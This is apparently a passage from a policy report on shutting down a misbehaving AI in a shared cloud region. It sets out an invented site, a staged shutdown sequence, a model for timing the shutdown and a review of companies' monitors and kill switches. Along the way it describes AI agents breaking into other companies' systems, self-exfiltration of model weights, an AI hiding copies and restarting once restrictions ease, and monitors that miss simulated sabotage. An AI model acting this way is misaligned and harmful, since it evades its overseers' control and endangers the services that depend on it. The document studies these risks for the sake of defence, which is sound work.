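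Both regimes protect finance, and banks can more easily pay for a second supplier than hospitals or small waterworks can. Neither regime guarantees that a firm could replace an AI model quickly. An exit strategy designed for changing cloud providers over several months would have been of little use on the evening of 12 June. Supervisors could ask each firm to switch off its main AI model for a day as part of its annual test and record which work stopped and which only slowed down.

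A test like that would also show whether a firm's fallback works, and there is a strong argument that some fallbacks should not use AI. Perez proposes redundancy and fallbacks independent of AI as part of planning for a failed shutdown. He argues that failure is normal in complex, tightly connected systems, so the law should prepare for it. If officials cannot stop a rogue agent, a hospital may have to disconnect its own AI tools to keep the agent out, and replacing them with another company's model might not be safe.

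The June withdrawal supports Perez's proposal, even though the fallback then was another AI model. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities in the Amazon researchers' report. If the government had applied the same standard to every model, it would have withdrawn Opus 4.8 and the obvious alternatives from other companies along with Fable 5. Customers had a fallback because the order covered only two models.

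Keeping enough staff to do all the work by hand is expensive, so an organisation that relies on AI could do so only for the few tasks that cannot wait. A radiology department, for example, could keep enough radiologists on duty to read every emergency scan without AI, and let routine scans queue. A regulator could require each essential service to show that it can run its urgent tasks for, say, 72 hours without any outside model. The industry standard for data centre fuel also sets its minimum in hours. Many services could probably meet such a requirement today, because their staff still remember how to do the work, but it would become harder and more expensive to meet each year that staff practised less.

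## A shutdown sequence for a shared cloud region

A law can specify who may order a shutdown, but operators also need to know what to switch off first. Past shutdowns are the best guide, although only some were deliberate.

| Event | Warning to dependants | What went off | Buffer or fallback | Order of restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | None | The whole pipeline | Fuel in petrol stations, which panic-buying drained | Some local lines by hand, then the rest |
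| Danish trains, 2022 | None | One supplier's servers | Almost none | Local trains, then long-distance |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | None | Windows computers running one program | Paper; phones | As technicians reached each machine |
| American Water, 2024 | None | Customer portal, billing | Plants ran without them | Portal and billing, then the rest in steps |
| Baltic grid, 2025 | Years | Lines to Russia and Belarus, already nearly idle | Spinning machines, standby stations | One connection, after a day of tests |
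| Iberian blackout, 2025 | None | A peninsula's grid | Hospital generators; a few hours of phone service | Power stations, then customers in blocks |
| Daejeon fire, 2025 | None | A whole building | Few working standbys | Cooling, network, then systems only loosely by importance |
| AWS in Virginia, 2025 | None | One database's address, then much of a region | Servers already running | Address records, machine leases, network settings, delayed jobs |
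| Fable 5 withdrawal, 2026 | None | Two AI models | Older models | Selected American institutions, then everyone |
| Virginia grid, 2026 | None | Grid supply to many data centres | Batteries and generators | No set order; back within 30 minutes |

Only the Baltic operators gave warning, and their separation went most smoothly, but having a substitute ready probably mattered more than warning. American Water and Anthropic gave customers no notice and seem to have done little harm, because staff could treat water without the billing system and most of Anthropic's customers could use an older model. Supeo's servers were a tiny loss compared with a government data centre, yet losing them stopped Denmark's largest railway operator.

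The events also differ in how closely the shutdown matched the danger. Colonial stopped moving fuel because of an attack on its office computers. The Fable 5 order was aimed at foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no way to cut off access by nationality, so everyone lost access. A shutdown order works best if it targets something the operator can already shut off separately.

Restarting usually took much longer than stopping, about 130 times as long for Fable 5, 530 times for Colonial and 650 times for Daejeon. A plan that covers only the stop therefore leaves out most of the time that dependants go without service.

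The closest thing to a staged restart of AI took place at OpenAI. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company paused its advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), engineers soon restored a limited, safer way to run code, then cleared the other workloads one by one. A significant number of workloads were still off in mid-August. The pause was expensive and slowed OpenAI's work, but it did not affect hospitals because none depended on those clusters.

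None of these events was a deliberate stop of a shared cloud region, and no intruder is known to have resisted the shutdown. The sequence below combines steps that have worked, or failed in ways that offer lessons, in different places, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

### An invented site

Suppose a cloud provider runs a 400-megawatt site, where AI clusters use 250 megawatts and general cloud computing uses the other 150. The provider has given the AI clusters their own network and power feeds, but the AI clusters and the general cloud both rely on one control plane, which runs in the general cloud. At 10 am on a Tuesday, the AI's developer finds that some of its agents are breaking into other companies' systems. An official orders a stop, and the provider cooperates.

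Three of the site's customers run essential services. All the figures are invented.

| Dependant | Uses the site for | Buffer | Fallback | Time to start it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | Patient records; AI that drafts notes | 8 hours of local copies | Standby records system with another provider; doctors write their own notes | 2 hours | Indefinitely |
| Rail operator | Sending speed limits to drivers | Until midnight, from copies on tablets | Printed limits | 1 hour | 3 days |
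| Water utility | Remote control of 40 unstaffed pumping stations | A few hours on the last settings | A crew at each station | 3 hours | 2 days |

The full sequence would run as follows, with times counted from the order.

| Step | Owner | Time | Hold point | Supporting case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the AI's outbound connections, then its credentials | Provider's network team; developer | 0 to 10 minutes | Equipment outside the clusters records no traffic leaving; withdrawn credentials fail | OpenAI's pause, 2026 |
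| Stop the AI clusters, 25 megawatts at a time | Provider | 10 to 30 minutes | Sign-in, address records and storage still work for other customers | Baltic separation |
| Move dependants to fallback | Each dependant, warned by the provider | 5 minutes to 4 hours | Each confirms by phone, or the time runs out | American Water; Danish trains as a warning |
| Ramp down the other 150 megawatts | Provider and grid operator | 4 to 7½ hours | Customers' data saved; voltage normal | Daejeon; Virginia grid |
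| Remove on-site power, only if needed | Site engineers, or the fire service | About 30 minutes, at any stage | Every supply locked off | Virginia grid; drone strikes in the Emirates |
| Verify | A team independent of provider and developer | Days | No sign of the AI on the machines due to restart | Colonial's malware scans |
| Restart in blocks | Provider, grid operator and verifiers | From about the second day | Last block stable; queues short | Spain's black start; AWS |

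**Connections and credentials.** Staff block the agent's outbound network access first, because it may hold keys that nobody has recorded, and the block stops it using any of them from this site. They then revoke the credentials they know about, while the control plane needed to do this is still running. They also have to turn off any software that reroutes the model's requests to other regions.

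Someone should phone the grid operator before any of this, because closing the links could itself remove a large part of the 250 megawatts.

After shutting down the first block of AI clusters, the provider runs a test transaction for each of the three dependants. If one fails, something that dependant needs is running inside the AI clusters. Parts of Google's London control plane similarly turned out to rely on a single zone. The provider can then restore the block without its outside links and move the missing service. Storage holding the AI's logs and weights stays on for investigators.

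In many emergencies the sequence could end here. If the AI never left its clusters, the general cloud stays on and the trains and pumps are unaffected. The hospital group loses only its note-drafting tool. The provider should go further only if it has evidence that the AI reached the general cloud, or cannot rule that out. Colonial's chief executive thought a one percent chance of compromise justified stopping his pipeline. By that standard the provider would nearly always continue the shutdown, so it needs a quick way to check whether anything has crossed the boundary.

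**Moving dependants.** The provider warns the dependants five minutes after the order, before it knows whether it will need to close the general cloud. It warns them this early because a late warning could leave forty pumping stations without anyone to run them, while an unnecessary one would only take up some staff time. The hospital group has to start its standby, because its local copies last eight hours and checking the site could take days.

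**The remaining load.** A grid could absorb a 150-megawatt reduction in minutes, so the software limits how fast the region can shut down. Staff in Daejeon needed three and a half hours to switch off one building, and this example allows the same amount of time. Jobs that can wait stop first, then ordinary customers' servers, then the essential services. Storage follows once it has finished writing. The control plane stays on until near the end because staff need it to switch off everything else, and the cooling shuts down last.

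**On-site power.** If the software will not stop, or the operator refuses to stop it, engineers disable the generators and then open the grid switches, leaving only the batteries, which run down within minutes. Separate power feeds let them do this to the AI halls alone. Cutting all 400 megawatts at once would be a small shock to a large grid, but neighbouring data centres might react to the change in voltage. Emanuel Bernabeu, chair of PJM's operating committee, said after the July 2026 event that data centres were disconnecting too early in response to an ordinary fault.

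If the AI is about to kill people, an official could go straight to cutting the power. Even then, it is worth first calling the grid operator and disabling the generators, which takes only a few minutes.

**Verification.** Electricity meters can show that the AI halls are off, but they are little help in the general cloud, where a copy of the AI on one 10-kilowatt server would add less than 0.01% to a 150-megawatt load. There, verifiers would need to examine network traffic, look for use of the agent's credentials elsewhere and inspect disks.

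Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that lifting containment before removing the threat brings the original problem back. He describes an AI that hides pieces of itself on consumer devices, along with a program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when restrictions ease. He also distinguishes accidents, which call for a circuit-breaker that resets quickly, from an AI that is working against its operators, which should stay contained until someone has verified that it is safe. In the example, the AI clusters should follow the stricter rule, while the general cloud could follow the quicker one if each block passes its checks.

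**Restart.** The water utility's crews reach the pumping stations by hour 3 and can stay for two days, so the utility's machines need to be running again by hour 51. The general cloud is off by hour 7½, which leaves the verifiers about 43 hours to clear those machines, or a little less if the restart is slow. If they can't finish in time, the provider could wipe the machines and load a backup from before the incident, but the utility would lose the data recorded since.

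The provider restores cooling and network equipment first, then the control plane and storage, then service to the water utility, the rail operator and the hospital group. Other customers follow in blocks, and the provider pauses whenever the queue for machine leases passes a fixed limit. Machines could start in what Gruetzemacher calls a safe mode, which allows diagnostics but not normal work. The AI restarts last, one cleared workload at a time. OpenAI restarted its largest held-back training run on 28 August, about six weeks after the events began in July, once it had met new safety and security requirements.

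### How long to wait before closing the shared part

A simple model helps with the choice between speed and care. Suppose the AI does harm at a steady rate of h per hour until the stop. Dependants lose D if the stop comes without warning, and their loss shrinks as they prepare, to D × exp(−t/T) after t hours. T is the time in which the loss falls to about 37% of its starting value. The total harm is:

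C(t) = h × t + D × exp(−t/T)

Each further hour of waiting costs h. It also saves dependants something, at a rate that starts at D/T and then falls. Waiting is worthwhile until the two are equal, which gives:

best delay = T × ln(D/(hT))

If hT is at least D, the best delay is zero. In other words, officials should stop the system at once if it would do as much harm in time T as the stop itself would do. With T = 2 hours and D = 100, in whatever unit measures harm:

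| Harm per hour, h | Best delay | Total harm | Total harm with an immediate stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.6 hours | 33 | 100 |
| 10 | 3.2 hours | 52 | 100 |
| 20 | 1.8 hours | 77 | 100 |
| 50 | None | 100 | 100 |

In the model, an AI that does 50 units of harm an hour with its outside links open might do 5 once they are closed. It is therefore best to close the links immediately and wait before shutting down the general cloud, which is why the invented site loses its links within minutes but keeps its general cloud for four hours. Waiting four hours instead of the optimal 4.6 raises the total harm only from 33 to 33.5 units, so the exact deadline matters little.

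Officials will rarely know h, but in this model they can use the average of their estimates. If there is a 20% chance that h is 50 and an 80% chance that it is 5, the average is 14 and the best delay is two and a half hours. The model can also roughly account for the risk of escape. Suppose the AI has a 1% chance each hour of copying itself somewhere beyond reach, which would do 1,000 units of harm. This adds 10 an hour to h and shortens a 4.6-hour delay to 2.4 hours. If an escape would do 10,000 units of harm, it adds 100 an hour and the best choice is to stop immediately. The best delay therefore tends to depend mostly on small chances of very large harm, which are the hardest to estimate.

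The model leaves out several things. Harm may grow faster as an AI spreads, and D would be larger for a stop that lasts a week than for one that lasts an afternoon. Real preparation often happens in steps. A standby that takes two hours to start gives no protection after ninety minutes, but with T = 2 hours the formula would already have reduced the loss by more than half. Some dependants will never prepare, however long officials wait. The model also measures deaths, money and lost data in the same unit and does not account for who bears them. An AI that learns of the delay could also take advantage of it.

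### Objections to stopping in stages

The first step of a staged shutdown should not wait for anyone, because delay gives a dangerous system time to act. The danger is greatest in what Gruetzemacher calls the self-exfiltration window, the short period after a capable AI gets free and before it has set itself up elsewhere. Even ten minutes may be too long. A model with 1 terabyte of weights could be copied out over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes, and large data centres have much faster connections. If the provider had already capped the AI clusters' outgoing traffic at 1 gigabit per second, the copy would take more than two hours. The argument for speed is much weaker for the general cloud, unless the AI has got into it.

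Another worry is that essential users could protect a model from shutdown. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) predicts that a model will become harder to withdraw as more people use it for more sensitive work, because customers, shareholders and perhaps regulators will press the developer to keep it running. It notes that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before much could depend on either. A developer might even welcome hospitals as customers because cutting them off would look reckless.

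A staged plan could make this worse if it let dependants block a shutdown. In the example, they get a warning and a deadline, and the shutdown goes ahead whether or not they are ready. Good fallbacks also reduce the protection an AI gets from having other systems depend on it. Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to authorise a necessary shutdown if they know the collateral damage will be manageable. He adds that this could deter an AI from attempting a takeover, a more speculative claim.

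O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting pre-approved, safety-critical customers keep using a model when everyone else loses it, but two of their scenarios show the limits of such exemption lists. In one, the developer considers keeping these customers connected but decides against it because attackers could break into their accounts. In the other, an AI has been hijacking requests to get more computing power, and the approved customers keep receiving corrupted answers after everyone else has lost access.

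It would be safer to exempt nobody from the AI stop and use the list only to decide who gets help and who restarts first. Companies would still lobby to be on it. A health or transport regulator could list specific functions, such as pump control, instead of whole companies, and remove any entry whose owner had not tested a fallback in the past year. The list will also have omissions, as South Korea found after grading its fire agency's rescue system too low.

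Finally, someone could attack the shutdown mechanism or set it off by mistake. Gruetzemacher wants circuit-breakers to fail safe, so that a compromised one disconnects the system. That is right for a dedicated AI cluster, but in a shared region it would let attackers cut off a hospital just by tampering with the switch. Automatic disconnection could therefore apply only to the AI clusters' outside links, while closing the general cloud would require two people in different organisations and a call back to a registered number.

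False alarms are another reason to separate mild responses from drastic ones. If a monitor checks ten million AI sessions a day and wrongly flags one in a million, it raises ten false alarms a day. Pausing ten harmless sessions a day is a nuisance, but no one could close a region that often. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild responses and a high one for drastic responses. They also warn that staff who see too many false alarms start to ignore the real ones.

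### What has to exist beforehand

The provider in the example knew three dependants, their buffers and their fallbacks. A real provider would need a dependency register. For each region, it would list the services that rely on it, how long each can continue without it, what replaces it, who supplies the replacement and a phone number that is answered at all hours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers sort their customers into individuals, businesses and safety-critical users, and contact the safety-critical users first. That would still miss a hospital that buys its software from another company, so suppliers would have to report their own essential customers too. EU banks already keep part of such a register. A complete register would also give an attacker a list of targets, which is a reason to divide it between regulators and keep copies offline.

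Separating the AI from the general cloud limits the effects of a shutdown more than any other preparation. This requires separate networks, credentials and power feeds, and no shared services that run only in the AI halls. The technology for blunt control already exists. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rate restrictions imposed at a data centre as having no technological hurdles, but give their lowest rating to restrictions built into chips or imposed through software. They say such tools must exist before anyone needs them.

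Their ratings cover whether authorities can restrict the AI, not whether neighbouring services stay online. Separation would also cost money, because a provider could no longer run AI on spare general-purpose capacity at quiet times, and it is hard to achieve where customers call a model from inside ordinary cloud software.

A fallback should not come from the same provider or, for an AI model, from the same developer. Gartner's *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI* recommends that companies build systems on the principle "don't trust the vendor". That would be expensive to apply everywhere. Wade (2026), in *In Plain Sight*, a paper on cloud resilience, advises removing single points of failure rather than scattering everything. He counts data centres, cables and any authority that an organisation relies on too heavily as single points of failure.

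Contracts can help. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to require fallbacks from customers in critical industries, and to exclude emergencies from uptime guarantees so that no contract pushes developers to bring a dangerous model back early. They concede that customers may ignore the requirement or build a fallback that does not work. Drills would reveal missing or faulty fallbacks. Dependants could disconnect from the region for a day each year, and the provider could separately isolate its AI clusters for an hour.

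Drills would also provide the figures missing from the delay model. If practice cut the dependants' preparation time T from two hours to one, the best delay at 5 units of harm an hour would fall from 4.6 hours to 3.0, and the total harm from 33 to 20.

Staff also need permission to act. In a scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, a model misbehaves overnight while the chief executive and the head of security are asleep, and the team leader on duty shuts it down by following a written plan. Colonial's supervisor had similar authority and used it within about an hour. Whoever has that authority would need to know which agents are running and which credentials those agents hold. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes American bills including the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency write standards for controlling AI agents.

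### What companies had built by late 2026

OpenAI has published the most detail. Its monitors examine a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. Axios reports that the company is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" and that, according to OpenAI, the current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. Thirty minutes is quick for a person woken at night, but it is longer than the 13 minutes the terabyte copy would take.

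Anthropic has focused on whether AI monitors can detect sabotage. Axios reports that Anthropic's monitor missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in every trial. The nonprofit evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking the system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. A shutdown can't start until someone notices the problem, so these results matter as much as the shutdown mechanism.

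Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's whole account, and block the credentials the agent needs. That covers much of the first step in the sequence for agents the product manages, but not for unregistered agents. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security proposed chips that run only with a valid licence. Such chips exist in some form but would need strengthening against determined attempts to bypass them.

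Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not appear to have published a procedure for stopping one tenant's AI while keeping a shared region running, though they may well have one. The repairs AWS promised after the Virginia outage would make a restart easier, but they concern accidental failures. The AI laboratories' tools stop models and agents. Later steps, such as warning a water utility or gradually reducing a building's power use, are the responsibility of cloud providers, grid operators and the organisations that depend on the region.

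Sometimes the developer cannot shut down its own model. Anthropic told a US appeals court in April 2026 that it cannot see, control or shut down its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). In that case, the Pentagon and whoever runs its computers would have to carry out every step of the shutdown.
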